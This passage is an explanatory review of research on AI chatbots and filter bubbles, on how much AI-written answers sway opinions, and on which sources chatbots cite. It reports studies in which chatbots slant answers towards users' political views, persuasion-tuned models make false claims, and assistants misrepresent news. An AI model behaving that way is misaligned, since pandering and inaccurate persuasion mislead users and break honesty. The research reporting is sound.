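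That figure is the weakest part of the study. The researchers told the simulated users to win the chatbot over and let them decide when they had succeeded. Some of the users' positions were also correct or close to indisputable, so a chatbot could agree with users on both sides without pandering. For example, the mainstream liberal argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, and the mainstream conservative argued that elections should be secure and transparent.

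The questions that every simulated user asked at the end are more informative. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" about 60–70% of the time after talking to the far-right user, and over 85% of the time after talking to a centrist or liberal. Most of the other answers mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. So the users learned the same fact, but the answers to the far-right user more often left room for doubt. *AI Pandering* reports in its supplement that answers about the causes of global warming and the safety of vaccines hardly varied with the user's politics.

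Recommendations varied much more. When the simulated users asked for books, over 90% of Grok's suggestions to the far-right user were by conservative authors, compared with less than 4% for the far-left user. Both chatbots also recommended news outlets that matched the user's politics. Sending people to different sources is the behavior in this research closest to what Pariser described, and it can still affect what they read after the conversation ends. Many of them may also want recommendations that fit their politics, which makes the practice harder to object to.

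The same researchers looked for pandering in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored the political vocabulary of both the user and ChatGPT in 7,674 conversations, counting "illegal immigrant" as conservative and "undocumented worker" as liberal, for example, and excluded requests for partisan essays. On a scale from −1 to 1, each additional point of slant in the user's words was associated with an additional 0.32 points in ChatGPT's reply. Across different conversations by the same person, the link was slightly stronger, at 0.42. The study has the advantage of using real conversations, but repeating someone's term is a mild kind of accommodation that people also make out of politeness. The conversations were also with older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

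### What stored memory adds

Most of these tests gave the chatbot only one session to learn about the user. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may have told it far more about themselves.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, set up ChatGPT accounts with typically Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programmes, then asked about other topics in new chats. The Republican accounts got more answers that mentioned the economy and local concerns, while the Democratic accounts got more that mentioned democracy and the wider world. The study was small, with only eight questions, and the researchers compared the answers mostly by reading them. They also had trouble getting ChatGPT to remember anything. Repeating an opinion ten times didn't work, and ChatGPT stored the Democratic user's view on abortion only after a discussion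 of eight messages. Users may therefore have little idea which of their remarks will shape later answers.

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale. They extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations. For each preference, they wrote a question with many good answers that touched on the same kind of thing in a different setting. They put each question to six models ten times, with and without memory software, and grouped answers that amounted to the same suggestion. They measured variety with entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers are equivalent and 1 if they divide evenly between two suggestions. Across five memory systems, entropy fell by about 34%. The share of questions that received ten equivalent answers rose from about 6% without memory to about 34% with it.

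Giving the models the entire conversation history hardly reduced variety on average. The narrowing came from the memory software, which picks out a few relevant items or condenses conversations into short notes. A note that the user distrusts nuclear power may influence the model more on its own than it did among fifty conversations about recipes and tax forms. If that is the reason, companies could reduce the effect without removing memory by changing how the notes are written and when the model receives them. Simple steps by users didn't close the gap.

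However, most of the questions were about subjects like science, art and literature, and the memory systems were published designs that may differ from what ChatGPT or Gemini uses. Less variety for one user also doesn't mean that two users get different facts. The loss of variety creates a filter bubble only if the missing answers would have challenged that user's views.

Abolishing personalisation also has a drawback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) accepts that personalised models could create bubbles, but points out that models trained on everyone's pooled preferences push people towards sameness. It cites an experiment in which prolonged use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. It recommends personalising within limits, with explicit requirements for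 diversity.

### The Washington Post experiment

The best evidence against the fear that chatbots create filter bubbles comes from The Washington Post, which tested AI answers on people who searched its website in October and early November 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 of them. About 27,000 saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 11,000 saw the same kind of list with an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles.

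Lee and colleagues used software to sort the Post's archive into 58 topics and called the 14 most widely read ones "shared". Readers with AI answers consumed 69% more information on shared topics, and the proportion who encountered any of it rose from 37% to 55%. They also read about a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics, which would be four for someone who read equally about four topics, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers therefore had both more in common and more variety, which one would not expect from Pariser's argument.

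But these results depend on what counts as consumption. Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as soon as it appeared on the screen, gave it the same weight as an opened article, and assigned it the average topics of the articles it cited. An answer that cites five articles will usually cover more topics than a single article, whether or not anybody reads it. When they counted only opened articles, the proportion of readers reached by shared topics fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%, and individual readers showed no significant change in concentration. The audience as a whole did open articles on a wider and less popular range of topics, a real but more modest change in behaviour.

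The experiment also measured which topics people read about, not which viewpoints. If one resident read that the nuclear plant would halve electricity bills and another read that it would double them, both would count as having consumed the same information. Participants also all searched the archive of a single newspaper, whose editors had already decided what to publish. The experiment is good evidence that putting an AI answer above a list of links doesn't necessarily narrow the range of subjects people come across, but it didn't test whether a chatbot that knows a reader's politics would slant the answer.

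### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because some systems had more information about the user than others. A search box on a news site gets only a few words. In Timoneda's conversations, the replies moved further towards the user with each opinion the user gave. On abortion, the effect of the user's identity on DeepSeek's and Mistral's replies roughly tripled between the first statement and the fourth. *AI Pandering* also found that tailoring increased modestly as conversations got longer. A study that asks one question in a new session will therefore find less tailoring than a regular user might get.

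Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that when researchers give a chatbot a political questionnaire, part of the slant they record comes from the chatbot adapting to the sort of person it infers is asking. If they are right, chatbots attribute political views even to the "blank" user in a new session, which other studies take as their baseline.

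Using simulated users has the opposite effect: it raises the estimates, because simulated users state their views more clearly and stick to them more firmly than most people do. *AI Pandering* therefore describes its estimates as a ceiling. Most real people mention politics only in passing. The WildChat logs show that some express conservative views one day and liberal views another, although the users of that free service were unusual in that they liked testing chatbots.

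How much chatbots adapt their answers to a user's views depends at least as much on the subject as on the chatbot. Chatbots barely changed their answers on climate change and vaccines, changed them somewhat on election fraud, and changed them freely on pizza and books. Results also differed among political subjects. Claude treated users alike on Catalan independence, where it nearly always declined to take a side, but not on abortion. DeepSeek usually took no side on abortion but readily sided with users on Catalonia. La Banca (2026) reports that Brazilian researchers also found models mirroring users who had told them their political views. Any general claim that chatbots do or don't create filter bubbles will therefore be wrong for some combination of chatbot and subject.

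The nuclear plant would probably fall in the middle. A chatbot is likely to give everyone the same, settled answer about whether reactors emit much carbon. That doesn't settle whether this town should build one, and a company has less reason to require strict neutrality on a local planning dispute than on abortion.

### Comparing real people who ask the same question

Researchers could settle much of this by applying Hannák and Sapieżyński's old method, with little change, to the logs of real users. They could choose a disputed question that many people ask in nearly the same words, such as whether a nuclear plant would lower their bills, and use those people's earlier conversations to separate likely supporters from likely opponents. They could then send each person's question again from an account with no history and list the arguments and sources in each answer.

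Because a chatbot's wording is partly random, researchers have to put the same question to an empty account more than once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two answers from empty accounts share 85% of their arguments, while a user's real answer shares only 70% with an empty account's. Chance explains the first 15 points of difference, and the user's history explains roughly the other 15. A further comparison would put a neutral version of the user's question to an empty account. Any change in the answer would come from how the person asked, which is the effect Leung and Urminsky describe, not the one Pariser describes.

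The size of the difference would matter less than its direction. If the chatbot omitted cost overruns when answering supporters and carbon savings when answering opponents, it would be filtering information the way Pariser wrongly expected Google to. If it gave both groups the same arguments and changed only the examples and tone, personalisation might even help, since people may be more willing to listen to an unwelcome fact in familiar terms.

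## How far a single answer changes what people believe

Both forecasts about chatbots assume that answers change minds. If residents kept their existing opinions, a chatbot could slant every answer about the nuclear plant and still do little harm. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly in short experiments, first with search results and then with AI-written answers. The reported effects vary enormously in size, and much of the difference comes from who took part and what else they knew.

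### Rankings that favour one candidate

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. In four of them, Americans read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the two on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a neutral order.

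The paper's main measure is the percentage by which votes for the favoured candidate rose. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,100 people from all 50 states, the rise was 37.1%. Of the 1,400 people who saw slanted rankings, 701 chose the favoured candidate beforehand and 961 did so afterwards. The candidate's share of the vote therefore went from 50% to 69%, a rise of about 19 points, so the 37.1% figure does not mean that 37 people in every hundred changed their minds. In three smaller experiments, with 102 people each, votes for the favoured candidate rose by between 36.7% and 63.3%.

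The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 national election. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters and slanted the search results towards one of the three main candidates. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%, from 728 to 805, an increase of fewer than four votes for every hundred participants.

The Indian result is the better guide to a real election. The Americans were undecided because they had barely heard of the Australian candidates (they rated their familiarity at 1.9 on a ten-point scale), and the mock search engine was almost their only source. The Indian voters knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign. Among the Americans, too, the increase was larger for people who knew little about the candidates (38.7%) than for those who said they knew more (19.3%). Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect might fade within hours,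 but suggest that weeks of slanted results would make it stronger. That may be true, but voters would also hear from other sources during those weeks.

They also offer a rough formula for the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

margin = share of voters online × share of those undecided × increase in votes

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and slanted rankings increase the favoured candidate's support among them by 25%, the gap between the candidates changes by 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 2% of voters. In a town of 1,000 voters, 80 would be undecided and online, with 40 of them already leaning towards the favoured candidate. Ten more would switch to that candidate from the other, changing the gap by 20 votes. With the Indian figure of 10.6% instead of 25%, the change falls to about 0.8%. Even this smaller figure assumes that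 all the undecided voters online rely on slanted rankings and that nothing else they read counteracts the effect.

### Attempts to reproduce and limit the effect

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner warning that the rankings were biased cut the increase to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result to show whom it favoured cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages favouring each candidate prevented the effect altogether.

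In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found that the effect isn't confined to elections. Among 1,137 people without strong views, slanted rankings raised support for the favoured opinion by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. But Epstein worked on both replications, and both used much the same procedure as the original.

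An independent team found something different. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side, and only the order varied. Most participants changed their opinions somewhat, but the size of the change didn't depend on the order.

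This doesn't quite refute Epstein and Robertson. Their participants saw a first page that was almost entirely one-sided, while Draws and colleagues always included both sides on the page. The main test also measured how far people moved but not in which direction, so it could miss a ranking that pushed people one way. In a follow-up analysis of direction, people who saw all the supporting pages first moved 0.50 points towards support on a seven-point scale, and people who saw all the opposing pages first moved 0.17 points away from it. People also tended to move towards the side whose pages they opened more often. So rankings seem to work mainly by steering what people read. A chatbot has more control over that, because the user reads whatever it writes.

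People who already have opinions are harder to study. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), researchers gave opinionated participants slanted search results, and 19% of all participants abandoned the search. The researchers think this was probably a reaction against the results. Most experiments in this field exclude people who already have opinions, though a town that has argued about a nuclear plant for two years would have many of them.

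### From a list to an answer

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) later tested giving people an answer instead of a list of search results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three experiments with 1,736 American participants, again using Australian candidates whom few of them knew.

In the first experiment, everyone saw slanted search results, and half also saw a box above them stating that one candidate was better. The slanted results alone raised votes for the favoured candidate by 44.1%, and the results with the box raised them by 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the box reduced the average number of results people clicked on from 4.25 to 3.35. In the second experiment, the researchers put the same kind of box above balanced results. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 38.6%, yet people's ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were didn't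 change significantly. Perhaps the participants had learned little from the balanced results and followed the recommendation in the box.

The third experiment replaced the list with a simulated voice assistant, which answered questions that participants chose from a menu. One answer raised votes for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, four by 59.5% and six by 65.8%, so most of the effect came from the first answer. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary search. Among 1,321 people who made three queries each, most of the change in attitudes came with the first query.

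These answers were far more one-sided than what a current chatbot would normally say. In one, the voice assistant told one group that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same sentence with the names swapped. American listeners who knew nothing else about either man could be expected to prefer whichever one was said to want closer ties with the United States.

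*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports an extreme case, in which three rounds of slanted replies from the same simulated assistant raised votes for the favoured candidate by 72.1%, then 91.2%, then 98.6%. If that candidate began with about half the votes, almost everyone ended up choosing them. No real campaign shifts votes that much, so the result is better evidence of how little information the participants had than of how much power a voice assistant would have over an electorate.

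In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) ran a more realistic test. A featured snippet is a passage that a search engine takes from a web page and displays above the links. The researchers recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views on school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a page with equal numbers of results for and against. The same four results always took the top four places, and the researchers varied which of them appeared as the snippet.

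People who saw a supporting snippet moved 0.55 points towards support on a seven-point scale, and people who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points away from it, a gap of 0.70 standard deviations. Only about 18% clicked on anything. Of the participants who hadn't already used the snippet's type of argument, 32% used it afterwards, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Yet participants' written explanations were often thoughtful, and some people questioned the snippet's source, so they weren't just copying it.

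### AI summaries above the links

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing Google's AI Overviews in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

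Each summary contained only information already on the page, so any effect had to come from selection and emphasis. Summaries of benefits made opinions 0.38 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. People spent no longer on pages with a summary than on pages without one.

The effects on other outcomes were weaker. Summaries of harms changed people's intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and their policy views by 0.23, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle to the top slightly strengthened its effect on opinions but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views, so including a summary seems to matter more than where it appears.

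These numbers could be too high or too low for real searches. The participants couldn't click on the links, so the summary had less competition than it would on Google. On the other hand, they hadn't chosen the subject and may not have cared much about the answer. The experiment also measures the effect a bad summary could have rather than the average effect, because Google's summaries aren't typically one-sided on purpose. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue or who trusted AI in general.

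*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. Participants then answered questions about strikes and school curricula, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the GPT-4o readers 3.57.

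A tenth of a point is small, and Karell calls the effects modest. The team deliberately chose obscure events, and Karell expects accounts of the September 11 attacks would have changed nothing. Still, this may be the most useful number here for understanding everyday use, because the request was neutral and the facts were right. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant, readers of every political leaning moved left, but a conservative slant mostly moved people who already leaned conservative.

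### Learning from a chatbot and learning from search

People who learn something often should change their minds, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily bad. Luettgau and colleagues, who also surveyed British voters, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the first trial, participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19). Before and after the research, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four subjects, so the two they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

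Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed that improvement by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range is wide enough that chatbots could be about a third worse than search or about 50% better. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 18 minutes on average instead of 20. Both kinds of research also moved people's political views in a progressive direction, by about the same amount.

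In a further trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter participants' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed. This conflicts with the experiments in which flattering chatbots hardened political opinions. The most likely reason is that these participants had facts to look up, which gives a chatbot less room to steer the conversation than an open discussion of politics does.

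Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion in *AI chatbots and political learning*, using two nationally representative experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Including Yu and colleagues, who studied debated topics, three teams have found chatbots roughly as good as search.

*The News with ChatGPT* compared 592,008 articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial, though slightly less partisan. In an accompanying experiment with 921 people in the US and India, those who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate news. The drop was largest for people who talked to a conversational chatbot.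 People may therefore feel better informed when they aren't, especially about news, where a model has to find recent sources instead of explaining a settled subject. All these experiments used older models, and current chatbots search the web much better.

### Chatbots told to persuade

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much chatbots can change opinions when their task is to persuade. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 different models about 707 political issues. The choice of instructions could make a model up to 27% more persuasive, and extra training up to 51%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, somewhat more than a third of the effect remained.

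In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The chatbots shifted people's preferences more than television advertisements typically do, again mainly by making factual claims, some of them false.

These experiments show roughly what a chatbot could achieve if its maker, or someone using its model, set out to change votes. They don't predict what happens when a resident asks whether the nuclear plant would lower electricity bills. As Rosen-Birch pointed out, an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade, and most chatbots usually present both sides of disputed subjects. The participants had also agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot that answered each of their doubts.

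However, these results aren't a strict upper limit on how much a chatbot can change beliefs. A small slant repeated over hundreds of conversations might have a larger total effect than one determined attempt at persuasion, but nobody has tested this.

### How the experiments compare

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein, US | Slanted ranking, before and after | Votes for the favoured candidate | Up 37.1% (about 19 points) | About 5 minutes |
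| Epstein, India | Slanted ranking, before and after | Votes for the favoured candidate | Up 10.6% (under 4 points) | Under 5 minutes |
| Draws and colleagues | Different orders of ten balanced results | Size of change in opinion | No detectable difference | About 3 minutes |
| Epstein and colleagues | One slanted spoken answer, before and after | Votes for the favoured candidate | Up 43.8% | One short reply |
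| Bink and colleagues | Supporting or opposing snippet above balanced results | Opinion, seven-point scale | 0.83 points apart | About 4 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues | One-sided AI summary or none | Opinion, six-point scale | 0.38 to 0.40 points | Under 5 minutes, with questions |
| Dolan | GPT-4o summary or Wikipedia | Opinion, five-point scale | 0.10 points | Two short texts |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot or search engine | Telling true statements from false | No detectable difference | 18 or 20 minutes |
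| Taylor and Richey | ChatGPT or Google | Learning | No substantive difference | One session |
| *The News with ChatGPT* | GPT-4o or Google News | Spotting misinformation | Worse with GPT-4o | One session |

The experiments consistently show that a one-sided answer can change the opinions of people who have no firm view. The effect is smaller when participants know more and when the answer is closer to what a chatbot would really give. People also seem to learn roughly as much from chatbots as from search, at least on established subjects.

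But the effect of a few minutes of reading is a poor guide to the effect of a year of daily use. Someone who relies on a chatbot might come to trust it more, or might catch a mistake and start checking its answers. Karell thinks small effects could accumulate, but they could also cancel out if different answers lean different ways. The participants in these experiments also didn't have to live with the result, whereas a resident who lives two miles from the proposed site has a good reason to read past the first paragraph.

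### Whether an answer has more effect than a list

The best available comparison comes from the experiments on Australian candidates. A slanted list raised votes for the favoured candidate by 44.1%, and a single spoken answer from a voice assistant raised them by 43.8%. On an 11-point scale of preference, the list moved participants by 1.96 points, a single answer by only 1.09, and six answers by 2.46. The list and voice assistant experiments used different elections and different participants, so modest differences between these numbers don't mean much.

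Another rough comparison gives a similar result. The snippet that Bink and colleagues placed above balanced results pushed opinions 0.83 points apart, while the most slanted ordering that Draws and colleagues tested pushed them 0.67 points apart. Both studies used a seven-point scale and participants with mild views.

There is no good evidence that one slanted answer changes a person's mind more than an equally slanted list does, though it does seem to take less reading to do so. The people given the slanted list spent about four minutes searching, while those using the voice assistant heard two or three sentences.

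For a whole town the format can still matter, because people who use a list don't all read the same thing. Suppose that reading one side's case moves a resident 0.4 points towards it, about as much as the one-sided AI summaries did. In the earlier example of ten links about electricity bills, 77% of residents open a page that says the plant would lower bills and 23% open one that says it wouldn't. Average opinion then moves 0.4 × (0.77 − 0.23), or about 0.22 points, towards the view that the plant would lower bills. If a chatbot gives everyone only the case for that view, average opinion moves the full 0.4 points, almost twice as far, even though no individual has been more strongly persuaded. If the chatbot's answer fairly presents both sides, average opinion may hardly move.

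A proper test would compare the two formats using the same content. Researchers could take a live dispute such as the nuclear plant, collect pages for and against it, and randomly give residents either a list of links or one answer written from the same pages. Within each format, half the participants would get material that favoured the plant and half would get material that opposed it. Independent readers would check that the list and the answer were equally slanted. Researchers would then measure the gap in opinion between the two halves and see whether it was wider for answers than for lists.

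Such an experiment would have to be large. If a slanted list pushes the two halves 0.5 standard deviations apart and an answer pushes them 0.6 apart, the difference to detect is 0.1. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error of that difference is 2/√*n*. Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* must be (2.8 × 2 / 0.1)², or about 3,100 people per group and 12,500 in all. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce the number, perhaps by half. The first answer-box experiment had 421 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size.

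Participants should include people with strong views, and they should be free to look elsewhere, as they would be at home. The researchers could let each person divide a real donation between the campaigns for and against the plant, so that their opinions have some consequence. They should also ask everyone again after a month, and have some participants use their assigned format every week for six months. The short experiments would have underestimated chatbots' influence if the gap widened week by week for answers but not for lists, and overestimated it if the gap disappeared as people talked to their neighbours and read the local paper.

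## Which sources chatbots rely on, and what happens to publishers

Residents might form the same opinion of the nuclear plant from a list of links as from a chatbot's answer, even though the two drew on different websites. The difference would still matter to the websites, because a visit from a resident can bring a newspaper advertising money or a new subscriber, while a mention in a chatbot's answer often brings neither.

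### The sites that search already favoured

Introna and Nissenbaum complained in 2000 that search engines gave some sites prominence at the expense of others, and recent measurements suggest this is still true. *Answer Bubbles* reports that when its 11,000 queries were run through ordinary Google Search, Wikipedia appeared on the first page for 81% of them, Reddit for 42% and Facebook for 36%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that five websites accounted for 47% of more than 240,000 first-page links. Sites that miss the first page get hardly any visitors from search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a click-through rate of about 0.6% for Google's second page.

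### What AI answers cite

In *Answer Bubbles*, GPT with web access cited a median of three sources per answer, while Google's first page showed nine or ten. GPT's most-used domains overlap little with Google's, and much of the difference comes from the types of site each uses. Encyclopedias and other reference works supplied 27% of GPT's citations, compared with about 10% of the links in both AI Overviews and ordinary results. News outlets supplied 7%, compared with roughly 2% for Google. Social media and forums supplied 0.1%, compared with 8.5% in AI Overviews and 13.4% in ordinary results. Someone who asked Google about living near a reactor might find a Reddit argument between people who live near one, while GPT would be more likely to cite Britannica or Reuters.

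These numbers come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answering questions that people had typed into Google around 2018. The sources also differed more between companies than between AI and search. Google's AI Overviews shared 68% of their top 100 domains with ordinary Google results and 24% with GPT.

Zhang and colleagues tested more systems and newer ones. They gave 55,936 queries, most about topics trending in summer 2025, to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to the search engines Google and Bing. The AI systems gave an average of 4.3 links per answer and the search engines 10.3. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% came only from the AI systems. That is partly because there were six AI systems and only two search engines, but an AI system and a search engine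 answering the same query also shared, on average, less than 40% of their domains.

The AI systems other than ChatGPT tended to select less popular sites. The median site that Google returned ranked 746th in the world by traffic and ChatGPT's ranked 713th, but Gemini's ranked 3,805th and Copilot's 3,912th. This could help small local news sites, but also unreliable ones. Using credibility ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI systems' news sources were no more credible overall than the search engines'.

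*Measuring Google AI Overviews* has the closest comparison, because each summary and the links below it came from the same Google page.

| Most frequent sites | Share of first-page links | Share of AI Overview citations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 47.0% | 20.0% |
| Top 10 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Top 50 | 67.6% | 48.3% |
| Top 100 | 72.3% | 57.1% |

The overviews spread their citations over more sites than the first page did, and almost 30% of the domains they cited didn't appear on that page. Zhang and colleagues likewise found less concentration in all six AI systems, although the difference from both search engines was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok.

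Much of the spread of sources in AI Overviews probably comes from citing big platforms less. Social media, forums and video sites made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations. Citing them less also helped raise the average credibility of the sources, which was 0.73 for the overviews and 0.61 for the first page on a scale from 0 to 1. But the top link alone scored 0.78, against 0.74 for the overviews on the same queries. So people who opened only the first result were already getting slightly more credible sources than the overviews cite, while people who read further down were getting less credible ones.

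### Why news looks different

For news, the evidence points the other way. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how concentrated five AI systems' citations were among news outlets with how concentrated visits to those outlets were. It used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. For example, if four outlets get 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country's news visits, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the same outlets get 60, 25, 10 and 5% of a chatbot's news citations, the index is 4,350, so the citations are 1.45 times as concentrated as the visits.

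In the median country, the real ratio was 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews and 2.08 for Gemini. The ratios fell to between 1.11 and 1.79 when Carragher counted all outlets with the same owner as one source.

This is consistent with the table above, because the two studies use different baselines. The table covers every kind of website and compares citations with Google's own links, many of which go to Facebook or YouTube. Carragher excluded such platforms and compared citations with what readers visit. An AI Overview can cite fewer platforms than the first page of results does and still draw on fewer newspapers than readers visit. Neither study compares the news outlets in AI answers with those in ordinary search results for the same queries, so neither shows whether AI has made search more concentrated. Carragher also concedes that a system citing only a few sources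 per answer may inevitably look somewhat concentrated.

A few outlets also dominate in smaller tests. Interface's policy brief *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) describes one by the British think tank IPPR, which put 100 news queries to four AI tools. A single outlet received 34% of citations to journalism. However, concentration isn't always a fault. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations of those it examined but cited higher-quality outlets. It also found that users' preferences depended on the length of answers rather than on which outlets they cited, so competition for users gives companies little reason to widen their sources.

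Using a second chatbot helps less than one might expect, because chatbots tend to favour the same outlets. Carragher calculates that the correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets would be about 0.26 if they were alike only in favouring popular ones, but the actual correlation was 0.65. This makes it more likely that two chatbots omit the same facts, but doesn't prove it, because they can cite the same newspaper and take different facts from it.

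### Whether answers match their sources

In the largest audit of news answers, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

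The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies aren't directly comparable. Public broadcasters are an interested party, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and the broadcasters want governments to regulate AI companies. The models have also changed a good deal since October 2025, but the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure when it called for new rules in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes newer audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, subtly making conspiracy theories seem legitimate.

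AI Overviews look better when researchers check them one claim at a time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used a language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The 11% of unsupported claims is an upper limit, because the researchers couldn't read cited social media posts, and some pages, such as weather forecasts, changed before they could check them. Accounting for the social media posts alone could lower it to about 5%. The pages supported 94% of political claims.

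An average overview makes about 13 claims, so even a low error rate per claim affects many answers. By the same count, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The broadcasters' figure looks much worse partly because it counts whole answers. The two figures also measure different things, since a claim that no cited page supports may still be true, and the journalists judged context as well as facts.

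A list of citations can also exaggerate how many sources shaped an answer. *Answer Bubbles* estimated how much of each cited page reached the summary. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages contributed 22 percentage points less than the average source in the same answer, while Wikipedia contributed 5 points more. A reader who sees a Reddit thread in the list might assume that the summary reflects what its users said. The thread may have deserved less space, but the study didn't assess that.

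The same study found that a GPT model used tentative words like "perhaps" 40% less when it had web access. The study's headline figure is a 60% drop, but that compares GPT without web access to Google's AI Overviews, another company's product. AI Overviews hedged 64% less than GPT with search on technology, while the two hardly differed on history and education. In a toolkit that accompanies their audit, the EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone among chatbots' faults.

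### What happens to clicks

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults whom the Pew Research Center tracked in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with an overview (26%) than after seeing one without (16%). In the same data, people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits.

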